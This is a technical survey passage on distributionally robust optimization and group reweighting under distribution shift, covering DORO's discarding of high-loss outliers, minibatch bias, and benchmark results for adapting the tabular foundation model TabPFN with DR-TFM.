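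Another option is to change the scores instead of the weights. If the loss divides the scores of B's members by three, the limiting boundary moves from 0.5 to 0.25, making B's margin three times as wide as A's. Adding a constant to the score changes the path of training but not the limiting boundary.

Last-layer retraining takes a network trained with ERM, replaces its final linear layer, and trains only the new layer on held-out data. It can work when the network has learned both the useful features and the misleading ones but its last layer relies too much on the misleading ones. The original version, deep feature reweighting, trains the new layer on equal numbers of held-out examples from every group, so it needs group labels only for the held-out data.

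Some researchers had reported gains from retraining the last layer even when the held-out data were not balanced by group. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, using pretrained ResNet-50 and BERT models. When the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, retraining did not improve on ERM. When the held-out set was better balanced, worst-group accuracy rose sharply. Two variants retrain the layer without group labels, one by balancing the classes and the other by weighting examples by how badly the first model predicted them. Both worked mainly because they also made the groups more balanced.

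Hill and colleagues also tested whether the features of each class had collapsed to a single point, which can happen late in training. This did not seem to happen within the usual number of epochs on any of their four data sets. The retrained layer approached the maximum-margin solution extremely slowly. Pretrained networks in common use may therefore stop well short of the limit where weights no longer matter, which would explain why balancing still helps.

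There is less evidence about weighting during pretraining. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) tests models that learn a new task from examples in their input. Weighting the simulated pretraining tasks to make their distribution roughly uniform gave some improvement under large shifts when the tasks came from a heavy-tailed distribution, and practically none for another family of distributions.

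The remedies with the best experimental support are early stopping, a penalty strong enough to prevent a perfect fit, and retraining the last layer on better-balanced data. All three usually require some examples with group labels, to choose the settings or to balance the data.

### How a few wrong labels take over the weights

A model that has not fitted all its data can have the opposite problem, in which a few examples receive too much weight. For example, a dataset might have 100 patients, of whom 90 are from group A with correct labels, 8 are from group B with correct labels, and 2 are from group A with wrong labels. The classifier gives the true label a probability of 95% for members of A and 50% for members of B, so the wrong labels get 5%. The cross-entropy losses are 0.05 for the correctly labelled patients in A, 0.69 for those in B and 3.0 for the mislabelled patients.

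The table shows the shares of the worst-case weight for three sets from the earlier section on reweighting. Each set is just large enough that the test population could be any tenth of the training distribution.

| | A, correct labels | B, correct labels | A, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (ERM) | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Cap of 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Chi-square radius 9 | 22% | 37% | 41% |
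| KL radius 2.3 | 21% | 6% | 73% |

The two mislabelled patients receive between a fifth and three quarters of the weight. If the model cannot distinguish them from the rest of group A, the next ERM step raises its confidence in A's true label, while the next DRO step lowers it under all three sets. The KL set is the most sensitive, and it gives less weight than ERM does to group B, which the trainer may have wanted to protect.

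In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) compared DRO with ERM on COMPAS, a data set of criminal records used to predict reoffending. DRO was less accurate than ERM, and its accuracy fluctuated from epoch to epoch. They then trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 training examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049. DRO became stable and accurate on the remaining data. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, DRO deteriorated badly and ERM only slightly.

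### Discarding the largest losses

The method they propose, distributional and outlier robust optimization (DORO), discards a fraction ε of the examples before looking for the worst case. For each minibatch, a small random batch of training examples, it does the following:

1. Compute the losses and sort them.
2. Discard the fraction ε with the highest losses.
3. Find the worst-case weights for the rest, and take a gradient step.

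With ε = 2%, DORO removes both wrong labels from the 100 patients. With a cap of 10, group B then gets 82% of the weight and group A gets 18%. With ε = 5%, DORO also removes three of the eight members of B.

The theory assumes that at most a fraction ε of the training data is arbitrary and the rest is clean. Zhai and colleagues proved that, if the tails of the loss are not too heavy, the model DORO finds has a worst-case risk on clean data close to the lowest possible. For losses with light tails, the gap shrinks almost in proportion to ε for DRO over the worst fraction, but only about as fast as √ε for chi-square DRO. No method can achieve better rates. Reducing contamination from 1% to 0.01% therefore shrinks the gap by a factor of almost 100 for DRO over the worst fraction and about 10 for chi-square DRO.

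In larger experiments, Zhai and colleagues used CelebA and CivilComments, a set of online comments that the model must classify as toxic or not. They defined 16 overlapping subpopulations in each.

| Method | CelebA, average accuracy | CelebA, worst subpopulation | CivilComments, worst subpopulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.0% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| DRO over the worst fraction | 82.8% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
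| The same with DORO | 92.9% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| Chi-square DRO | 83.9% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| The same with DORO | 82.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

DORO raised the accuracy in the worst subpopulation in every comparison, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap in all of them except the one for the worst-fraction method on CelebA. Zhai and colleagues chose the best model using subpopulation labels in the validation data. They tried several ways of choosing without these labels and found none satisfactory.

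The method cannot distinguish between a rare group and errors if both have high losses. On CelebA, the best ε was about 0.5% in one series of tests, and the smallest subpopulation makes up about 0.8% of the data. A slightly larger ε could discard that whole subpopulation if the model does badly on it.

In the original two-group example, where the model has no inputs, the data would be identical whether the 10% of people with outcome 1 were a real group or clerical errors. DORO with ε = 10% discards all of them and predicts 0, which is right if they are errors. If they are real and their share rises to 0.3, the risk of predicting 0 is 0.3, compared with 0.21 for ordinary DRO over shares up to 0.3. The trainer needs outside evidence to tell which case holds, for instance from checking a sample of the records.

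Theory that covers both known groups and arbitrary labels is at an early stage. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) gives guarantees for a single neuron under squared error, measured against the best such neuron for the worst reweighting of the groups. The paper leaves language-model pretraining to future work.

### Worst cases within a minibatch

Deep learning computes each gradient from a minibatch. The average loss in a minibatch is an unbiased estimate of the average over all the data, but the worst-case loss in a minibatch is a biased estimate of the overall worst case. Suppose 10% of examples have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, so the mean loss on the worst tenth is 1. In a minibatch of ten, the worst tenth is one example, and its loss is 1 only if the batch contains a high-loss example. This happens 65% of the time, so the estimate averages 0.65. With batches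 of 100, it averages 0.88. Averaging over more batches of the same size does not remove the bias.

DORO's discarding step has a related problem, because it discards the same number of examples from every batch while the number of wrong labels varies. With 2% wrong labels and batches of 100, it always discards two examples, but 13% of batches contain no wrong labels and 32% contain three or more.

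One solution is to keep a running weight for each example or group and update it a little after every minibatch, as Sagawa and colleagues do for groups. While the weights are held fixed, the weighted loss is an ordinary average, which a minibatch can estimate without bias. In *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025) combine running weights with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. Their optimiser, ALSO, replaces the fixed radius with a penalty on the KL divergence between the running weights and a reference set of weights. They proved that ALSO converges to an approximate stationary point without assuming a convex loss.

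Gradual updates also prevent overreaction early in training, when a high loss may only mean that the network has not yet learned an example. Feoktistov and colleagues note that setting weights to their exact worst-case values can cause overfitting to outliers. Some earlier optimisers reduce noise by storing past gradients for every example, which takes too much memory for large networks. With 50,000 images and 11 million parameters, the stored gradients would have 550 billion entries.

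ALSO had better average results than AdamW, a common version of Adam, on all 14 tabular data sets tested, many of which had shifts over time or unbalanced classes. The gains were mostly small. On six of the eight regression tasks, ALSO's root mean squared error was less than half a percent lower than AdamW's. DRAGO, an earlier DRO optimiser designed for fast convergence, did worse than AdamW on 13 of the 14 data sets.

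## Measured comparisons on shifted data

Methods compared on shifted data often receive different information about the test distribution. For instance, Sagawa and colleagues gave group DRO the group labels, and in one simulation Li and colleagues gave DRO the exact size of the shift. A measured gain may come from this information rather than from the worst-case objective.

The comparison also depends on the measure of accuracy. Mean group accuracy is the accuracy under a test distribution in which all groups are equally common. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy under any mixture of the groups. Importance weights that equalise the groups' shares are meant to raise mean group accuracy, while group DRO is meant to raise worst-group accuracy.

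### Tabular benchmarks up to 2024

In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt (2023) compared standard models, distributionally robust learners and domain generalisation methods, which try to learn a model that works in new environments. They concluded that improving accuracy on the training distribution would probably improve accuracy on shifted data too. They also expected gains from robustness to label shift, and from combining losses such as group DRO with better network architectures.

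*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* cites evidence that DRO with chi-square, KL or Wasserstein sets was ineffective against real shifts in tabular data. The paper studies shifts in the distribution of labels given inputs. A ball around the training distribution can contain many such shifts, but its worst case may not resemble the shift that occurs.

Results from 2026 support Gardner and colleagues' expectations about label shift and combined methods more than their expectation about ordinary accuracy.

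### A constructed shift with a known best answer

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) studies networks pretrained on many tables. Such a network takes a labelled table, called the context, and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. The paper's main example is TabPFN version 3.

The first experiment is a simulation in which a hidden attribute and the label are each 0 or 1. The two agree in 90% of the training rows but only 50% of the test rows. Their four combinations form the groups. In training, the two groups where attribute and label agree each make up 45% of the rows, and the other two make up 5% each. At test, every group makes up 25%. There are two inputs. The first, x₁, predicts the attribute fairly reliably. The second, x₂, is normally distributed with standard deviation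 0.6 and mean −0.5 for label 0 or 0.5 for label 1.

The best rule for the test distribution ignores x₁ and predicts label 1 when x₂ is positive. It is right for about 80% of every group. The density ratio is 0.56 for the majority groups and 5 for the minority groups. Importance weighting with these ratios leads to this rule if the sample is large enough, but it reduces the effective size of the training sample from 2,000 to about 720. Group DRO on the error rate leads to the same rule, because no other rule has a higher average accuracy over the four groups, so none can have higher accuracy in its worst group.

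TabPFN had a mean group accuracy of about 66% and a worst-group accuracy of about 31%. The best possible classifier for the training distribution also averages 66%, with an accuracy of about 97% on the majority groups and 35% on the minority groups, so TabPFN's low scores don't simply reflect a failure to learn from the training data. That classifier's accuracy falls from 91% under P to 66% under Q because x₁ helps predict the label in training but not at test.

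Kim and colleagues proved a related result for ERM with two groups, where a misleading feature always agrees with the label in the first group and always disagrees with it in the second. As the first group's share rises above one half, the second group's risk minus the first group's risk never falls.

### Adapting the pretrained model with DRO

For each new row, TabPFN gives every context row an attention weight. The predicted probability of a label is the total weight on the context rows with that label. For one set of weights, the formula is

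weight of context row i proportional to exp( kᵢ · (u ⊙ s(u)) )

where the vector kᵢ represents the context row, u represents the new row, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The function s(u) is a small network that stretches or shrinks each coordinate of u. The method of Kim and colleagues, DR-TFM, trains only this network, which has 8,320 of the model's 53 million parameters.

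Attention weights resemble importance weights, but they differ for each new row. In the simulation, the median share of weight on a row's own group rose from 0.23 to 0.56 for minority rows after adaptation and fell from 0.97 to 0.64 for majority rows.

DR-TFM does not need group labels. The version called GR infers groups and then applies group DRO:

1. Use TabPFN to represent each training row as a vector of 512 numbers.
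2. Cluster the vectors separately within each label, and treat every cluster as a group.
3. Use 70% of the training rows as the context and compute the groups' losses on the other 30%.
4. Train the small network by group DRO on these losses.

The final model is the version from training with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, where the groups are again inferred. The number of clusters is based on the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well clusters separate. This gave two clusters per label, and so four groups, on every data set.

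Another version, MS, uses the multi-source set from the earlier paper by Kim, Jo, Ha and Chae. Each source is a cluster of context rows, and its label relation is what the original TabPFN predicts from that cluster alone. Each row's vector can move by up to 0.2.

### Results on five data sets

The main experiment used five public data sets.

| Data set | Outcome to predict | Training rows | Attributes that define the groups |
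|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 26,048 | Marital status, race, sex |
| Bank | Customer opens a term deposit | 32,551 | Age, housing, marital status, length of last call |
| Default | Credit card default next month | 21,600 | Age, sex, amount of credit |
| Shoppers | Online session ends in a purchase | 8,877 | Traffic type, visitor type, weekend |
| Taxi | Ride lasts over 30 minutes | 9,139 | Pickup month, weekday, direction |

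Each attribute has two values, which combine with the two labels to form four groups. Kim and colleagues computed the mean and worst accuracy over these four groups and averaged each figure over the attributes. The training and test rows come from the same data set, so the shift comes from how the measures weight the groups.

This shift changes the distribution of labels given the inputs, because each group is defined partly by its label. About 85% of the sessions in Shoppers end without a purchase, but weighting the four groups equally is equivalent to testing on a population in which half the sessions end in one.

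The next table shows averages over the five data sets and three runs. GEORGE, an earlier method, clusters the features of an ordinary network and then trains a new network with group DRO. LSR weights examples using estimated densities.

| Method | What it uses besides labelled training data | Mean group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, ERM | Nothing | 72.1% | 44.7% |
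| XGBoost (boosted trees) | Nothing | 72.9% | 46.0% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | Nothing | 72.8% | 46.0% |
| TabPFN | Nothing | 73.8% | 47.9% |
| TabPFN, fine-tuned by ERM | Nothing | 73.9% | 48.0% |
| KL DRO | Nothing | 69.0% | 43.2% |
| DRO with a cap on the ratio | Nothing | 69.1% | 45.6% |
| Chi-square DRO | Nothing | 70.0% | 47.8% |
| LSR | Nothing | 70.8% | 51.7% |
| DistPFN | Unlabelled test inputs | 73.2% | 46.6% |
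| GEORGE | Inferred groups | 72.7% | 62.9% |
| DR-TFM (MS) | Inferred sources | 79.1% | 69.3% |
| DR-TFM (GR) | Inferred groups | 79.3% | 72.6% |
| Group DRO, neural network | True groups | 76.5% | 71.8% |
| TabICL with a balanced context | True groups | 80.1% | 72.0% |
| DR-TFM (GR) | True groups | 79.3% | 73.7% |

Newer pretrained models hardly changed worst-group accuracy. Without adaptation, the highest was 49.3%, from TabPFN-3.5. Adapting TabPFN with inferred groups raised worst-group accuracy by almost 25 points. The three f-divergence methods had lower mean group accuracy than ERM. Two of them had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than ERM, and KL DRO had lower. Kim and colleagues took the results for these three methods and LSR from a 2025 paper by Tong and colleagues.

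DR-TFM produced gains on every data set, but their size varied. Each cell below gives the mean group accuracy followed by the worst-group accuracy, in percent.

| Method | Adult | Bank | Default | Shoppers | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, ERM | 73.5 / 45.3 | 71.9 / 42.0 | 63.7 / 28.5 | 76.4 / 50.1 | 75.3 / 57.4 |
| XGBoost | 77.1 / 52.6 | 68.7 / 33.9 | 64.8 / 30.7 | 78.0 / 55.4 | 75.8 / 57.6 |
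| TabPFN | 75.3 / 49.2 | 73.1 / 43.0 | 64.8 / 31.1 | 79.6 / 58.3 | 76.0 / 58.2 |
| GEORGE | 77.5 / 60.2 | 81.7 / 73.3 | 62.7 / 56.6 | 77.5 / 71.6 | 64.0 / 52.8 |
| DR-TFM (MS) | 79.8 / 67.4 | 85.0 / 78.4 | 69.2 / 57.9 | 84.5 / 77.1 | 77.1 / 65.8 |
| DR-TFM (GR) | 79.6 / 67.9 | 85.0 / 80.1 | 69.4 / 60.4 | 85.8 / 81.7 | 76.7 / 72.8 |
| Group DRO, true groups | 78.2 / 73.9 | 81.6 / 75.5 | 67.2 / 61.8 | 80.3 / 76.3 | 75.2 / 71.5 |

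The improvement over TabPFN in the worst group was largest on Bank, at 37 points, and smallest on Taxi, at 15 points. GEORGE's results were much less stable than those of DR-TFM. On Shoppers, the standard deviation of GEORGE's worst-group accuracy over three runs was 14.5 points, compared with 0.5 for the GR version of DR-TFM.

GR also improved the other four foundation models that Kim and colleagues tried, raising each model's average worst-group accuracy on the five data sets by 15 to 22 points.

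### Weighting and DRO with the same group labels

None of the 30 baselines weights the training loss by the true density ratio between groups. The closest equivalent is the balanced context, which gives the pretrained model TabICL equal numbers of examples from each group. The context therefore resembles a sample from the test distribution implied by mean group accuracy. This is a form of importance weighting, but it has no worst-case objective because TabICL's parameters do not change.

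The balanced context raised TabICL's worst-group accuracy from 47.5% to 72.0%, while group DRO with true groups raised TabPFN's from 47.9% to 73.7%. Since the two pretrained models started with nearly equal accuracy, most of the gain does not require DRO. The gain also depends on how a method uses the group labels. When Kim and colleagues used them to select context rows whose attribute was hard to predict, TabICL's worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%.

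The next table adds results from ACS Income, which consists of US census records split by state and has the same prediction task as Adult. All three methods use true group labels, and each cell again gives mean and worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | Five data sets | ACS Income, same state | ACS Income, new state |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL with a balanced context | 80.1 / 72.0 | 79.9 / 76.1 | 79.5 / 76.2 |
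| Group DRO, neural network | 76.5 / 71.8 | 79.8 / 78.0 | 79.0 / 76.0 |
| DR-TFM (GR) | 79.3 / 73.7 | 79.9 / 77.2 | 79.2 / 76.9 |

The balanced context has the highest mean group accuracy in all three settings, and a DRO method has the highest worst-group accuracy, as their objectives would suggest. But the balanced context and DR-TFM differ by at most 1.7 points. Almost all of DR-TFM's worst-group advantage on the five data sets comes from Default, where it leads by 7.6 points, and Bank, where it leads by 3.4. On Shoppers, the balanced context leads by 2.9 points. The comparison also uses different pretrained models, so small differences may not be due to the objective.

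A trainer who knows that the labels will be equally common at test could also adjust the predictions without group labels. If only the label shares change on Shoppers, a purchase becomes more likely than not when TabPFN's original probability of a purchase exceeds 15%. Predicting a purchase above this threshold would apply importance weighting for label shift without retraining, but the baselines do not include this method.

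Kim and colleagues fine-tuned TabPFN with each training loss weighted inversely to the frequency of its label. Worst-group accuracy was 48.4%, compared with 48.0% without the weights. The balanced context had a far larger effect, so fine-tuning may have ended before the weights had much influence.

### Worst-case weights on the same model

The f-divergence results in the main table came from neural networks trained from scratch, so they cannot show how f-divergence sets would work with TabPFN. Kim and colleagues therefore trained TabPFN's small scaling network with chi-square DRO. A radius of zero is ERM. The radii below use the earlier definition, which has no factor of one half, and the cells give mean and worst-group accuracy in percent.

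| Chi-square radius | Five data sets | ACS Income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3 / 47.3 | 78.7 / 65.3 |
| 0.89 | 73.2 / 47.2 | 78.0 / 63.3 |
| 4.5 | 69.7 / 37.8 | 76.9 / 59.4 |
| 32 | 69.5 / 37.2 | 77.0 / 59.6 |
| 162 | 69.4 / 37.1 | 77.2 / 60.1 |

Every positive radius in the table lowered both measures, so DRO would not have done better than ERM here even if Kim and colleagues had tuned the radius on the test data. For Shoppers, a radius of 0.96 is enough to include a population in which the labels are equally common and nothing else changes. The three largest sets therefore contain this population, so the result is not explained by the sets being too small.

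These results agree with Hu and colleagues' objection to f-divergence sets for classification. A version of their remedy, giving all examples in an inferred group the same weight, worked much better with the same pretrained model and trainable parameters.

### Tuning, inferred groups and cost

Kim and colleagues also varied which part of TabPFN they trained. With ERM, worst-group accuracy was between 45% and 49%, whether they trained a small input adapter, the scaling network or all the parameters. With DRO over inferred groups, it was between 67% and 73%. Training the scaling network gave the best DRO result, 72.6%, compared with 69.0% for training all the parameters.

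The gap of more than 20 points does not isolate the effect of the worst-case objective, because DRO also had the inferred groups and used them to choose which version of the model to keep, while ERM followed the standard fine-tuning procedure. Elsewhere in the study, the boosted trees' settings were chosen by ordinary validation loss, and the ERM neural network's settings were fixed. An ERM model chosen for its worst-group validation accuracy might have done better.

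How well inferred groups work also depends on how many there are. The table shows worst-group accuracy when Kim and colleagues fixed the number of clusters.

| Clusters per label | DR-TFM (GR), five data sets | GEORGE, five data sets | DR-TFM (GR), ACS Income within states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 63.8% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 68.4% | 44.0% | 73.0% |
| 6 | 63.9% | 48.3% | 72.2% |
| 8 | 61.4% | 44.5% | 72.6% |

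With more clusters, the adversary can concentrate its weight on a smaller part of the data, which may have little relation to the groups used for evaluation. The silhouette score chose two clusters without group labels. This was the best choice on the five data sets but not on ACS Income, where the number of clusters mattered much less.

The GR version averaged 24 seconds per result, including the time to choose settings. Ordinary fine-tuning of TabPFN took 214 seconds, group DRO on a neural network 144 seconds, and LSR about 86 minutes.

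Computing time also limits how many radii a trainer can try with other DRO methods. Liu and colleagues report that their software library cut the time to fit KL DRO on 10,000 examples from 32 seconds to 2.3 seconds. For DRO over shifts in the inputs alone, the time fell from more than two hours to less than three seconds. These figures measure speed, not accuracy on shifted data.

### Training in one state and testing in another

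ACS Income also provides a natural shift. Kim and colleagues trained on one US state and tested on another. They used no data from the test state for training or validation, except that DistPFN uses the unlabelled test inputs. The distribution of inputs and the distribution of labels given inputs may both differ between states. The groups combine income with race or sex. The cells give mean and worst-group accuracy in percent.

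| Method | What it uses | Arizona to Massachusetts | Massachusetts to Michigan | Michigan to Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Nothing | 78.0 / 62.0 | 79.7 / 72.0 | 76.8 / 59.0 |
| TabPFN | Nothing | 78.0 / 61.6 | 79.7 / 71.9 | 76.8 / 59.1 |
| Chi-square DRO, neural network | Nothing | 74.5 / 61.2 | 74.2 / 68.5 | 71.3 / 53.1 |
| DistPFN | Unlabelled test inputs | 78.8 / 65.2 | 79.4 / 71.6 | 76.7 / 58.6 |
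| DR-TFM (GR) | Inferred groups | 78.4 / 69.7 | 78.7 / 66.4 | 78.5 / 68.8 |
| DR-TFM (MS) | Inferred sources | 80.1 / 73.8 | 78.8 / 70.5 | 78.6 / 71.4 |
| Group DRO, neural network | True groups | 79.2 / 76.2 | 79.3 / 76.2 | 78.4 / 75.5 |
| TabICL with a balanced context | True groups | 80.1 / 78.2 | 79.6 / 75.0 | 78.9 / 75.4 |

Inferred groups helped when the training data came from Arizona or Michigan, but not when it came from Massachusetts. In that case, the GR version's worst-group accuracy was 5.4 points lower than plain TabPFN's when tested in Michigan and 6.1 points lower when tested in Massachusetts. The four other foundation models also lost 1.5 to 13.3 points in both tests. With true groups, TabPFN gained 4.5 points in Michigan and 2.3 in Massachusetts. Kim and colleagues suggest that the inferred groups may not have matched the ones used for evaluation.

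True groups improved GR's worst-group accuracy far more on the three pairs of states than on the five data sets. Averaged over the three pairs, accuracy was 76.9% with true groups and 68.3% with inferred ones, a difference of 8.6 points, compared with 1.1 points on the five data sets.

Training on data from the state where the model will be used does not always give the best worst-group accuracy. In Michigan, TabPFN scored 71.9% when trained on Massachusetts data and 63.5% when trained on Michigan data. XGBoost scored 72.0% and 62.8%, respectively. A likely explanation is that the two income classes are more evenly balanced in the Massachusetts data, which suits a measure that weights them equally. The Massachusetts-trained and Michigan-trained models were tested on different Michigan samples, but a difference of 8 or 9 points is too large to come from sampling alone.

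Changing the state has little effect when training uses the true groups. For group DRO on a neural network, training in another state instead of the test state lowered worst-group accuracy by 2.7 points in Massachusetts, 0.5 in Michigan and 2.9 in Arizona. The accuracy measures hold the groups' shares fixed, so these losses mainly reflect changes in the inputs within groups. Because the losses are small, the experiment is a weak test of methods designed for large changes within groups.

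DistPFN is the only method in the table that uses information about the new state. It estimates a correction for label shift by comparing TabPFN's average predictions on the unlabelled test inputs with the label shares in the training data, and uses the ratio to adjust each prediction. It gained 3.6 points in the worst group from Arizona to Massachusetts and lost up to half a point in the other two cases. It could not help on the five data sets, because a shift that exists only in the measure can't be detected from the test inputs.

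Kim and colleagues do not report ordinary accuracy, which weights each resident equally, for the new state. The table therefore doesn't show whether robust training raises or lowers the number of residents classified correctly there, or how DRO compares with DistPFN on this measure.
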